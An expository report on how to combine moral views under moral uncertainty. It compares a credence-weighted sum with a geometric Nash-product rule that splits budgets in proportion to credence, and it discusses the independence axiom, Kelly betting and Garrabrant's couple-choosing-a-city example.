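# Combining moral views by a geometric mean: proportional splits, the independence axiom and exploitability

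## Choosing when several moral views might be right

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. Someone may know every relevant fact about how farms treat pigs and still be unsure whether eating pork is wrong, because they are unsure how much a pig's suffering counts. Philosophers ask what such a person should do while the doubt lasts. In one sense, they should do whatever the correct theory requires. But there seems to be another sense of "should", which *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) illustrates with a woman who packs waterproofs on a day that stays dry. Carrying them turned out to be unnecessary, but packing them was sensible if rain was likely enough. A theory of moral uncertainty is meant to identify which choices are sensible in that way when the doubt is moral. Some philosophers deny that the comparison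 with rain holds, but work on how to combine moral views mostly assumes that it does.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, find little serious philosophical work on how to choose between moral views before the end of the twentieth century, apart from a burst among Catholic theologians in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. They also describe a flaw in the simplest rule, which is to obey whichever theory seems most likely. Suppose a person is 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is true but spreads that confidence evenly over ten variants, and gives the remaining 10% to egoism. Each variant gets 9%, so egoism wins, and the person may have to do something that they are 90% sure is wrong. A better rule would take account of every theory the person finds plausible. This report covers two such rules, which differ in whether they add or multiply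 the theories' evaluations.

### A donor with two moral views

A donor has $10,000 to give to poverty relief, animal welfare or both. The donor has 60% credence in a moral view that favours poverty relief and 40% in one that favours animal welfare. A moral view is a moral theory together with its own numerical scale for how good options are. A credence is the donor's probability that a view is correct, and the credences sum to one. The donor is certain of the facts, including what each dollar would buy. Both views value money linearly, so on each scale the last dollar given to the favoured cause adds as much as the first. For simplicity, a dollar given to the other cause adds nothing.

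Linearity matters because it removes a simple reason to split the money. If poverty relief had diminishing returns, the donor could sensibly fund the best projects there and then switch to helping animals.

The two rules use satisfaction, which is how far an option lies above a zero point on one view's scale, averaged over any chance events. For each view, let the zero point be the case where its favoured cause gets nothing, and let the whole budget count as 1. If a donor gives a fraction x of the money to poverty relief, satisfaction is then x on the poverty view's scale and 1 − x on the animal view's.

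The weighted sum multiplies each view's satisfaction by a weight, such as the credence in that view, and adds the results. When the weights are credences, philosophers call choosing the option with the highest sum "maximizing expected choiceworthiness", where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option. For the donor, the sum is 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x. It grows with every dollar moved to poverty relief, so under this rule the donor should give everything to poverty relief.

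That verdict assumes that full funding for animals counts for as much on its scale as full funding for poverty relief does on the other. If it counted for twice as much, the comparison would be 0.8 against 0.6 and all the money would go to animals. The tipping point is a ratio of 1.5, where every division of the money scores the same, including giving it all to one cause. The donor could then split the money but would do no better by splitting it.

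The geometric rule raises each satisfaction to the power of its credence, multiplies the results, and picks the option with the largest product. For the donor, the product is x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4. It peaks at x = 0.6, as the next section shows, so the rule recommends $6,000 for poverty relief and $4,000 for animals. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, an explainer from December 2025, treats the exponents as votes. Credences of 60% and 40% amount to three votes against two, so the donor could equally maximize x·x·x·(1 − x)·(1 − x), which has one factor per vote.

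| Poverty relief / animals | Weighted sum | Geometric rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 80 / 20 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 / 100 | 0.40 | 0 |

The last column contains zeros because an option at either view's zero point has a product of zero, however well it does on the other view's scale.

Many people find the 60/40 answer natural. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a donor choosing between global health and the future, and treats giving 60% to global health as plausible at first sight. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) call the general idea Proportionality: someone with x% credence in a theory should use x% of their resources as that theory recommends. They report that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars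 in roughly this way. They concede that Proportionality gives no guidance when resources can't be divided, as when a bystander must either push a man in front of a runaway trolley or not. The geometric rule can at least rank such options, since it needs only a measure of how well each option satisfies each view.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

The case against the geometric rule starts from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. The theory is about prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A prospect with more than one possible outcome is called a lottery. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its classic form in the 1940s. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) sets out four conditions, or axioms, that characterize it.

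Completeness requires that, for any two prospects, the agent likes one at least as much as the other. Transitivity requires that an agent who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, also likes X at least as much as Z. Continuity requires that an agent who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers some lottery between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other lottery between X and Z. So no outcome is so good or so terrible that even the smallest chance of it determines the agent's preference.

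Independence needs stating in full. For any prospects X, Y and Z, and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, if the agent prefers X to Y, then the agent prefers

- a lottery with probability p of X and 1 − p of Z

to

- a lottery with probability p of Y and 1 − p of Z.

Under the independence axiom, mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two prospects never changes which one the agent prefers. Gustafsson's example is a coin toss that decides between a trip to Freedonia and a trip to Sylvania. In a second version of the toss, only the Freedonia trip comes with travel money. Anyone who would rather go to Freedonia with the money than without it should prefer the second version, because Sylvania is equally likely in both and so gives no reason to choose between them.

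*On The Independence Axiom* describes the other three axioms as relatively uncontroversial and independence as the one that does the "enormous structural work". By the expected utility theorem, an agent satisfies all four exactly when some function assigns each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher probability-weighted average utility. The theorem doesn't fix the function's unit or zero. Adding 100 to every utility leaves rankings by average unchanged but can easily change rankings by product, so the geometric rule needs a zero point from somewhere else.

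Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set up both rules by assuming that each moral view handles ordinary risk as the theorem's axioms require, and that its numerical scale comes from the theorem. They admit that this is awkward, since some moral theories judge a gamble by its worst outcome. The dispute is over whether the axioms should also apply to the donor's overall preferences, after the views have been combined. At that level, the weighted sum satisfies all four axioms, while the geometric rule violates independence.

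### Before and after chance

If the donor added a coin toss to the decision, it would involve two sorts of probability. The 60% and the 40% measure belief about morality, while the chances of heads and tails belong to an event in the world. Expected utility theory can accommodate both. Its theorists often read probability as degree of belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern read it as objective chance. The geometric rule treats the two separately, first averaging over chance within each view's scale and then multiplying across views.

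Suppose the donor draws a ball from an urn with six red balls and four blue ones. Red sends the whole $10,000 to poverty relief and blue sends it all to animals. Before the draw, expected satisfaction is 0.6 on the poverty view's scale and 0.4 on the animal view's, just as with the 60/40 split. After the draw, one view's satisfaction is 1 and the other's is 0. The geometric rule uses the expectations from before the draw, so it gives the urn the same score as the split, about 0.51. A rule that multiplied the satisfactions after the draw would give zero for either colour.

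Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin and give everything to one cause, and they count this against the geometric rule. The worry is fair, because if people like splitting because both causes receive money, a rule that is indifferent between the split and the coin toss doesn't capture what they like about it.

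Under a principle called ex ante Pareto, an agent should not choose an option if another has a higher expectation, before the draw, on every view's scale. Suppose a worse urn has five red balls, three blue and two white, and drawing white loses the money. Its expectations are 0.5 and 0.3, against 0.6 and 0.4 for the original urn, so the principle forbids choosing it over the original. Both rules also reject the worse urn, because raising every view's satisfaction raises both the sum and the product. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi combines this principle with the four axioms to single out the weighted sum.

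### Where the geometric rule came from

The rule began as a theory of bargains between people. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two rational people should agree on when several deals would benefit both. He set each person's utility to zero at the point where they fail to cooperate, and proposed three conditions on a fair agreement. First, the bargainers never settle for a deal if another would give both of them more in expectation, which is ex ante Pareto applied to two people. Second, removing deals they would not have chosen does not change their choice. Third, if their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally. Nash proved that the only solution meeting all three conditions is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two gains. The quantity that the geometric rule maximizes is therefore called the Nash product.

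Nash's own example shows how multiplying gains differs from adding them. Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. On Nash's figures, if Bill gives Jack a book for a pen, a toy and a knife, Bill gains 18 and Jack gains nothing. No swap has a higher total. In Nash's solution, Bill also gives up a whip, a ball and a bat, so he gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The total falls from 18 to 17, but the product rises from 0 to 60.

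In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) moved from people to moral views by imagining a parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the uncertain person does what the parliament decides. Someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism might live mostly selfishly but give part of their income to research on existential risks. Bostrom, who was developing the idea with Toby Ord, called it a kind of metaphor and "a bit under-determined".

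Greaves and Cotton-Barratt made one version of it precise. They dropped the voting, replaced Nash's bargainers with moral views, and used the credences as exponents. Their 2019 draft tentatively judged the result inferior to at least one form of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. In the published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which of the two is better.

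Garrabrant (2022) arrived at the same formula separately and with more enthusiasm. *Geometric Rationality*, his series of posts on the forum LessWrong, groups Nash bargaining with several other methods that maximize a geometric average. One of them is Kelly betting, which sizes bets to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth. *The Geometric Expectation*, a post in the series, suggests that people naturally lean towards such averages and that the forum's intellectual culture had moved them too far away. Another post, "Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational", accepts that the approach is not rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's (VNM) sense.

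### The question in dispute

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent may combine moral views by a rule that violates independence. One position is that it may not, because violating the axiom exposes the agent to a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes this as a situation where an agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what offers were coming. Defenders of resolute choice answer that the agent can avoid this by choosing the best overall plan at the start and following it even where a fresh look would favour something else. Others argue that independence may be a sound requirement on one person's gambles but still the wrong standard for balancing rival moral views. A final position keeps independence and holds that the donor gives up nothing by doing so, since some ways of reaching a proportional split respect all four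 axioms.

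## How the geometric rule divides a budget in proportion to credence

The rule that gives the donor a 60/40 split has a general form. Write u₁(a) for the value of option a on the first moral view's scale, d₁ for the zero point on that scale and p₁ for the credence in that view, and use the same letters with a 2 for the second view. The geometric rule picks the option with the largest value of

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂

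with one more factor for each further view. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take this formula from bargaining theory, where its name is the asymmetric Nash solution. Nash's own product had no exponents, so it gave both bargainers equal weight.

An option is eligible only if it is at or above the zero point on every view. Without this condition, a deal that harmed both sides could be chosen under Nash's product, because two losses multiply to a positive number.

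### The same rule in logarithms

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the logarithm of the score above is

p₁ log(u₁(a) − d₁) + p₂ log(u₂(a) − d₂).

Because a logarithm rises whenever the number inside it rises, the option with the largest product also has the largest credence-weighted average of logarithms.

In *The Geometric Expectation*, Garrabrant prefers the product because the geometric average of several sums of money is itself a sum of money, whereas a "log dollar" is hard to interpret. This advantage is smaller with moral views, since their scales have different units. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concede in a footnote that multiplying values from two such scales isn't strictly defined. One must first choose a numerical version of each scale, but the choice doesn't affect which option wins.

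Logarithms measure change by ratios, which helps explain how the rule ranks options. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much to a logarithm as going from 0.4 to 0.8. Suppose the credences are even, and one option is worth 1.5 on both scales while another is worth 2 on the first and 1 on the second. The weighted sum ties them at 1.5. The geometric rule scores them 1.5 and about 1.41, because going from 1.5 to 1 divides one satisfaction by 1.5, while going from 1.5 to 2 multiplies the other by only about 1.33. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, who use a similar pair of options, call this moral risk aversion.

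### From credences to shares

Suppose the donor has credence p in the poverty view and gives it a fraction x of the budget. The quantity to maximize is p log x + (1 − p) log(1 − x), whose slope is

p/x − (1 − p)/(1 − x).

At the maximum the slope is zero, so p(1 − x) = (1 − p)x. Multiplying out gives p − px = x − px, so x = p. The slope falls as x grows, so there is only one maximum.

At the 60/40 split, moving $100 from animals to poverty relief raises poverty funding by about 1.67% and cuts animal funding by 2.5%. Weighted by the credences of 0.6 and 0.4, both changes come to 1%, so a small move in either direction gains nothing. At an 80/20 split, moving $100 to animals raises their funding by 5% and cuts poverty funding by 1.25%. After weighting, the gain is 2% and the loss is 0.75%, so the donor should keep moving money to animals.

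The 60/40 split scores 0.510, barely more than the 0.500 for an even split. The curve is nearly flat around its peak, so a donor who misjudges their credence by a few points loses very little. The score drops sharply near the ends, to about 0.16 for a 99/1 split in favour of poverty relief.

The same reasoning applies to any number of views, provided that each view assigns value to a different cause and that this value is linear in the money the cause receives. At the maximum, the ratio of credence to share is the same for every cause. Since the credences and the shares both sum to one, each share equals the corresponding credence.

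The result still holds if each view gives some value to the other cause. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor, also with credences of 60% and 40%, who faces such a case. On each view, a dollar given to the less favoured cause does a fifth as much good as a dollar given to the favoured one. If d% of the money goes to the first cause, the donation is worth 100 + 4d on the first view's scale and 500 − 4d on the second's. The lowest possible value is 100 on both scales. With the zero points there, the satisfactions are 4d and 4(100 − d), and the product again peaks when 60% goes to the first cause, though other zero points would move the peak.

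The proportional split is harder to keep without linearity. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Harry Lloyd considers a version of the choice between global health and the future where value on the health view's scale grows with the square root of the money. A quarter of the budget then brings half of the possible satisfaction. Raising a square root to the power 0.6 is the same as raising the original number to the power 0.3, so with zero points at each view's worst outcome the product is x^0.3 × (1 − x)^0.4, where x is the share for global health. The product peaks at x = 3/7, so global health gets about 43% of the money despite a credence of 60%. With another zero point, which the paper works through in detail, the share is about half.

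Because these scales come from preferences over gambles, a square-root scale means the health view is cautious about risk. Lloyd sees no reason why a cautious view should receive less money. One could reply that the health view does well by its own standards, since 43% of the money gives it about 65% of its maximum satisfaction. But that reply abandons the aim of dividing money in proportion to credence. The geometric rule depends on satisfaction, and it divides money in proportion to credence only when satisfaction is linear in money.

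### Rescaling a view and copying a view

Suppose someone multiplies every satisfaction on the animal view's scale by a million. The second factor in the donor's product becomes (1,000,000 × (1 − x))^0.4, which is about 251 × (1 − x)^0.4. Every split scores about 251 times as much as before, so the ranking of splits stays the same and 60/40 is still the best. In the logarithmic form, the change adds a constant to every score. The weighted sum, however, becomes 0.6x + 400,000(1 − x), which is highest when the donor gives everything to animals.

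The geometric rule doesn't require a common scale for different moral theories. This matters because there is no agreement on how to compare their scales, or whether the comparison makes sense. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of an absolutist theory, which has only permissions and prohibitions, and a form of utilitarianism that has only better and worse outcomes. They doubt that one universal scale could fit both.

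The geometric rule also offers some protection against fanaticism, in which a tiny credence in enormous stakes determines a decision. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's cases, a donor is very confident that the best use of some money is to protect a child from malaria, but has a tiny credence in a religion that teaches that the same money could save a soul from eternal damnation. If the religion's stakes are large enough, maximizing the weighted sum gives it all the money. Under the geometric rule, a donor with one-in-a-million credence in the religion would give it one cent out of $10,000, provided that value on each view is linear in the money spent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt judge the rule somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than the weighted sum but not immune, since some zero points let a view with very little credence dictate the choice.

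Some versions of the weighted sum have the same protection. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss one that adjusts the scales before adding, for example by making the distance between the best and worst available options equal to 1 on each. This cancels any factor of a million. In the donor's case the sum becomes 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x), which is largest when all the money goes to poverty relief. A person who only wants to avoid comparing stakes across theories would therefore need a further reason to prefer the rule that splits the money.

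The second property is that splitting a view into identical copies, and dividing its credence between them, doesn't change the recommendation. Suppose the donor decides that the animal view is really two views, with 20% credence each, that agree about everything. The product now contains (1 − x)^0.2 × (1 − x)^0.2. Exponents add when the base is the same, so this equals the original factor, (1 − x)^0.4. The weighted sum also has this property, since 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

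"My favourite theory", the rule of following the theory with the highest credence, fails this test for the same reason that it favoured egoism over ten variants of utilitarianism. If the donor splits the poverty view, which has 60% credence, into two identical views with 30% each, the animal view, at 40%, becomes the favourite and gets the whole budget.

Together, the two properties mean that the donor's uncertainty about how much animals matter has no effect on how much money animals get. Suppose the two halves of the animal view differ only in that animal suffering matters a million times more on one than on the other. In the geometric product, they still combine into a single view with 40% credence, because the factor of a million drops out. Someone who thinks such comparisons are meaningless will welcome this, but for someone whose moral uncertainty is mostly about how much animals matter,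 the rule ignores most of that uncertainty.

### Two options and three

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove a general version of the donor's result (their Proposition 1). It applies when there are two options, each ranked higher by a different view, the agent can mix them by a lottery, and each view's zero point is its worst outcome. The geometric rule then gives each view the same expected satisfaction as it would get from a lottery between the two views' favourite options, with each view's credence as its chance of winning. Bargaining theorists call this lottery the random dictator.

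The proof repeats the donor's calculation. Let the first option have probability λ. The first view's expected satisfaction is λ times the gap between its best and worst outcomes, and the second view's is 1 − λ times its own gap. The gaps are constants, so they don't affect the ranking. The rule therefore maximizes λ^p × (1 − λ)^(1 − p), which peaks at λ = p.

Proposition 1 extends the rule to choices about indivisible things, with odd results. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a bystander at a trolley track has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man and 90% in a theory that forbids it. Without lotteries, pushing and not pushing both score zero, since each is the worst outcome on one of the theories. If lotteries are allowed, the best option is a 10% chance of pushing him. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a similar lottery within their own theory, which one of them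 finds plausible and another finds wildly unattractive.

The stakes also have no effect on the result in choices of this kind. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone with 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% credence that it is as bad as cannibalism. If eating meat is permissible, this person only slightly prefers it to vegetarian food. Refraining looks sensible, because the person loses little if the first view is right and avoids something terrible if the second is. But when the only options are to eat the meat or refrain, Proposition 1 implies that the person should eat it with 60% probability. This insensitivity to stakes protects the donor from the religion's claims about hell, but it also prevents the rule from giving extra weight to a serious moral risk.

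A third option changes this, because the result can then depend on how each view values it relative to the other two. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's Example 4, the first option is worth 1 on the first view's scale and 0 on the second's, and the second option reverses these values. The third is worth 0.7 on both. For the donor, it might be a charity that serves free vegetarian school meals in a poor country. Giving it all the money scores 0.7, compared with 0.51 for the 60/40 split, so the donor should stop splitting and fund the meals.

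The whole budget goes to the school meals for any credence in the poverty view from 0.3 to 0.7. If a donor with credence p in that view moves 1% of the budget from the meals to poverty relief, satisfaction rises by 0.003 on the poverty view's scale and falls by 0.007 on the animal view's. Since both start at 0.7, the move is worthwhile only if 0.3p > 0.7(1 − p), which means p must be above 0.7. By symmetry, moving money to animals is worthwhile only if p is below 0.3.

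The weighted sum funds the school meals over the same range, as long as the two scales are comparable as they stand. The meals score 0.7, poverty relief scores p and animal welfare scores 1 − p. So a preference for good compromises isn't special to the geometric rule. The two rules differ outside that range. At 80% credence in the poverty view, the weighted sum gives all the money to poverty relief, while the geometric rule gives a third to poverty relief and the rest to the meals.

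A proportional split is sometimes foolish, and in those cases multiplying satisfactions avoids it. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor who is evenly divided between a theory on which it is good to create happy people and a theory on which it is wrong to create anyone. If half the money pays for fertility treatment and half for contraception, the effects cancel out and the donor achieves nothing on either view. Preventing malaria has some value on both theories. Let f, c and m be the shares spent on fertility treatment, contraception and malaria prevention. On the paper's figures, the two theories' satisfactions are 10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m respectively. Their product is 9m² − 100(f − c)², which is largest when all the money goes to malaria prevention.

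### Kelly's horse race

Splitting in proportion to probability has a much better-known defence in gambling, which John Kelly published in 1956. Bettors still use the rule. Suppose two horses race at even odds, so that a winning bet returns twice the stake. The favourite wins with probability 0.6 and the other horse with probability 0.4. A bettor with $100 could put it all on the favourite, or could match the probabilities by putting $60 on the favourite and $40 on the other horse.

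| | $60 and $40 | $100 on the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth after one race | $120 or $80 | $200 or $0 |
| Mean after one race | $104 | $120 |
| Mean after ten races | $148 | $619 |
| Chance of ruin within ten races | 0% | 99.4% |

In the later races, the bettor stakes all remaining wealth in the same way. Betting everything on the favourite has the higher mean every time, but after ten races it leaves a 0.6% chance of having $102,400 and otherwise nothing. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020) notes more generally that maximizing expected wealth means staking everything on one horse and losing it all the first time that horse loses.

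With the proportional stakes, wealth grows in the long run by a factor of 1.2^0.6 × 0.8^0.4 per race, or about 1.02. At that rate, $100 becomes roughly $750 after a hundred races if the favourite wins sixty of them. The growth factor is exactly twice the donor's score of 0.510, because it comes from the same formula with winning stakes doubled. No other division of the stakes makes wealth grow faster. *Managing losses in exotic horse race wagering* (2015) calculates that someone who can keep cash in hand should stake 20% of their wealth on a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. Betting $60 on one horse and $40 on the other amounts to the same bet, because $40 on each side cancels out and leaves $20 of the $100 on the favourite.

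*Adaptive strategy in Kelly's horse races model* (2022) gives a formula that shows why matching the probabilities is best. The long-run growth rate equals the distance, measured by relative entropy, between the true probabilities and those implied by the bookmaker's odds, minus the distance between the true probabilities and the bettor's stakes. The first term is what the bettor gains from the bookmaker's mistakes. The second is what they lose through their own, and staking 60/40 reduces it to zero. If the bettor has to stake everything each time, the odds affect how fast wealth grows but not the best way to divide it. The scale of a moral view likewise has no effect on the choice.

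### How far the analogy with betting goes

Mathematically, then, the donor and the bettor are solving the same problem. Whether Kelly's reasons carry over is less clear.

The case for the criterion depends on repeated betting. *Optimal Betting* (2025) derives it from the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent results approaches its expected value. Each race multiplies the bettor's wealth and so adds a term to its logarithm. Over many races the average of those terms approaches its expectation, so the bettor should maximize the expected logarithm of wealth. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) warns that this strategy outperforms every other only in the limit and under assumptions that real gamblers can't meet. *Managing losses in exotic horse race wagering* reports that even in gambling, many people stake half of what the method recommends.

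The donor's position lacks the features that make the argument work. Horse races have results, whereas the donor may never find out which moral view is correct. If one view is correct, it is correct every year, so ten years of donations are less like ten independent races than like a series that the same unknown horse is bound to win, with the results kept secret. Wins and losses would not average out over such a series, so the law of large numbers would not apply. With probability 0.6, staking 60/40 would make wealth grow by 20% in every race, and with probability 0.4 it would make wealth shrink by 20% in every race, however long the series lasted.

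Donations also don't compound. A bettor who loses everything can't bet again, but a donor who gives a year's budget to the wrong cause wastes only that year's money, because next year's income arrives as usual. Without compounding, matching probabilities is a mistake even in gambling. Suppose a game pays $1 for each correct guess at the winner of the two-horse race. Always guessing the favourite earns 60 cents a race on average, while guessing the favourite 60% of the time and the other horse 40% of the time earns 52 cents.

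A Kelly bettor also differs from the geometric rule in obeying independence, and this difference matters more for the dispute about rationality. The bettor takes the logarithm of wealth in each possible outcome and then averages over chance, and so maximizes expected utility, with the logarithm of wealth as the utility function. (Bets that risk losing everything need separate treatment, because zero has no logarithm.) Garrabrant accepts in a comment that Kelly betting can count as rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. The geometric rule instead averages over chance within each moral view before taking logarithms.

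The order makes a practical difference. Suppose the bettor doesn't divide the $100 but draws a ball from the urn with six red and four blue balls, then bets it all on the favourite if the ball is red and on the other horse if it is blue. The mean is still $104, but the chance of losing everything is 48%. A Kelly bettor would refuse this gamble, whereas the donor who follows the geometric rule regards the same urn as exactly as good as the 60/40 split. The success of Kelly betting at the racetrack is therefore no evidence that an agent can safely violate independence.

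Garrabrant also argues for Kelly betting without relying on the long run. In "Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority", a post in *Geometric Rationality*, he treats a person's hypotheses as if different parts of the person believed them. Each part should control a share of the money equal to the probability of its hypothesis. The part that believes in the favourite stakes its $60, the other part stakes its $40, and the person therefore bets 60/40. Maximizing expected wealth would instead let the larger part bet the other part's $40 as well.

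This argument suits moral views better than betting on horses, because it needs no repeated bets and the donor never has to learn which view was right. But it assumes that a part with 40% credence is entitled to 40% of the money. A credence measures how likely a view is to be correct, and it isn't obvious why likelihood should give a part the right to spend. Kaczmarek and colleagues, whose own theory gives each moral view a share similar to this one, defend this assumption partly by arguing that moral uncertainty calls for the best compromise between the views rather than the best gamble.

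Lloyd takes seriously the worry that proportional splits appeal to us only because of a bias. When a pension provider offers four bond funds and one stock fund, many investors put four-fifths of their savings in bonds, and when it offers four stock funds and one bond fund, many put four-fifths in stocks. The geometric rule wouldn't repeat this mistake, since copying a view doesn't increase its share, but the example shows that people can find a split natural for no good reason. Lloyd answers that, on reflection, the intuition for proportional splits holds up far better for moral uncertainty than for uncertainty about facts. But this is one philosopher's report, and it gives readers who feel no such difference little reason to favour a proportional split more for the donor's two views than for the bettor's two horses.

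## Why the geometric rule breaks independence

A donor who follows the geometric rule is indifferent between the 60/40 urn and the 60/40 split. This indifference conflicts with the independence axiom, and the conflict is easiest to see with even credences.

### A coin toss that beats both of its outcomes

Suppose the donor has 50% credence in each view and must give the whole budget to one cause. Funding poverty relief is worth 1 on the poverty view's scale and 0 on the animal view's, or (1, 0) for short. Funding animal welfare is worth (0, 1). Both options have a geometric mean of 0, so they tie. Now suppose the donor can toss a fair coin and fund poverty relief on heads or animal welfare on tails. Before the toss, expected satisfaction is (0.5, 0.5), which has a geometric mean of 0.5^0.5 × 0.5^0.5 = 0.5. The donor therefore prefers tossing the coin to either of its possible outcomes.

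This can't happen under expected utility theory, because the utility of a lottery is an average of the utilities of its outcomes, and an average is never larger than the largest number in it.

The donor prefers the fair coin to poverty relief. If each option is mixed with an even chance of animal welfare, the fair coin becomes a lottery with a 25% chance of poverty relief and a 75% chance of animal welfare, and poverty relief becomes the fair coin. Independence therefore requires the donor to prefer the 25/75 lottery to the fair coin, but the geometric rule ranks the fair coin higher, scoring it 0.5 and the lottery 0.43.

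The violation doesn't depend on the zeros in this example. Options worth (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) both score 0.4, and a fair coin between them still scores 0.5. On a graph with satisfaction on one view's scale along the horizontal axis and satisfaction on the other's along the vertical, any lottery between two options lies on the straight line that joins them. Options that tie under the weighted sum also lie on a straight line, so a lottery between two of them ties with both. Under the geometric rule, tied options lie on a curve that bows towards the origin. The straight line between two points on that curve runs above it, so a lottery between two tied options scores higher than either.

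In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves uses this preference for lotteries to answer a suspicion that the geometric rule is just a weighted sum with some special way of setting the scales. The two rules are different because a weighted sum never ranks a lottery strictly above all of its outcomes. Greaves finds it "not obvious" whether the preference is also an objection to the geometric rule.

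### A couple choosing a city

Garrabrant's case against the axiom involves two people rather than two moral views, but the arithmetic is the same. Alice and Bob are a married couple choosing where to settle for life. Alice prefers Atlanta, but Bob has a stronger preference for Boston, so they would move to Boston if those were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, which would be much better for Bob than either city and about as good for Alice as Boston. They agree to go if the offer comes. If it doesn't, they plan to move to Atlanta, because Bob already does so well in the more likely case.

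Garrabrant gives no numbers, so the satisfactions in this table are illustrative values chosen to fit the story. Alice and Bob have equal weight. The last column omits the exponents because equal exponents don't affect the ranking.

| | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Boston | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| California | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.2856 |
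| California, otherwise Boston | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.276 |

Each plan gives an 80% chance of California and a 20% chance of a fallback city, which is Boston in one plan and Atlanta in the other. With Atlanta as the fallback, Bob expects 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta, yet they prefer "California, otherwise Atlanta" to "California, otherwise Boston". These preferences violate independence because both plans contain the same chance of California.

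The ranking flips because Bob's good prospects in California make a gain to Alice in Atlanta count for more. When the couple swap Boston for Atlanta, Bob loses 0.4 and Alice gains 0.2, so the swap is worthwhile only if a unit of satisfaction for Alice counts for more than twice as much as a unit for Bob. Under the geometric rule with equal weights, a small gain counts in inverse proportion to what the person already has, so the value of a unit for Alice relative to one for Bob is Bob's satisfaction divided by Alice's. In Boston this ratio is 0.6/0.3, or exactly 2, and it falls as they move towards Atlanta, so the swap is a bad one. In the plans, the likely job in California raises Bob's expected satisfaction. The ratio starts at about 3.1 with Boston as the fallback and is still about 2.5 with Atlanta, so the swap is a good one.

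The probability of the job offer therefore determines which city they should fall back on. If q is the chance of the offer, the plan with Atlanta leads by 0.08 × (1 − q) × (2q − 1). Atlanta is the better fallback when q is between 0.5 and 1, and Boston is better when q is below 0.5. An agent who obeys independence would choose the same fallback at every q below 1.

A weighted sum keeps the exchange rate between the partners' satisfactions fixed. If the couple added their satisfactions, Boston would beat Atlanta by 0.9 to 0.7, and the plan with Boston would beat the one with Atlanta by 1.22 to 1.18. The lead shrinks to a fifth because the fallback matters only a fifth of the time, but Boston can't fall behind. Critics think a trader could exploit the couple's reversal, while Garrabrant thinks the couple can avoid this by keeping to their plan.

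The same reversal can occur without chance events. Suppose Bob gets a legacy from an aunt, worth 0.5 to him wherever the couple live. Boston is now worth 1.1 to Bob and 0.3 to Alice, and Atlanta is worth 0.7 to Bob and 0.5 to Alice. The products are 0.33 for Boston and 0.35 for Atlanta, so the geometric rule now favours Atlanta, even though Bob would get the legacy in either city.

The legacy and the job offer have the same effect because independence depends partly on how a rule treats such additions. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin consider rankings that depend only on how satisfied each person is. They prove that such a ranking obeys independence if and only if it stays the same both when a constant is added to a person's satisfaction in every option and when everyone's satisfaction is multiplied by the same positive number. The constant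 may differ from person to person.

The geometric rule needs a zero point, but it doesn't need a common scale that sets the size of one view's unit relative to another's. A rule that obeys independence does need such a scale, though it can do without the zero point.

### Rankings and choices

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that independence is a condition on rankings, whereas their rule is a choice function, which picks the best option from a menu and leaves the rest unranked. They therefore adapt the axiom by reading a preference between two options as a claim about what the agent may choose when only those two are available. If the agent may choose either option when the only options are poverty relief and animal welfare, the adapted axiom implies that the agent may also choose either when the only options are poverty relief and a lottery between the two causes. The geometric rule can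 violate this by requiring the lottery, because the lottery's product is larger.

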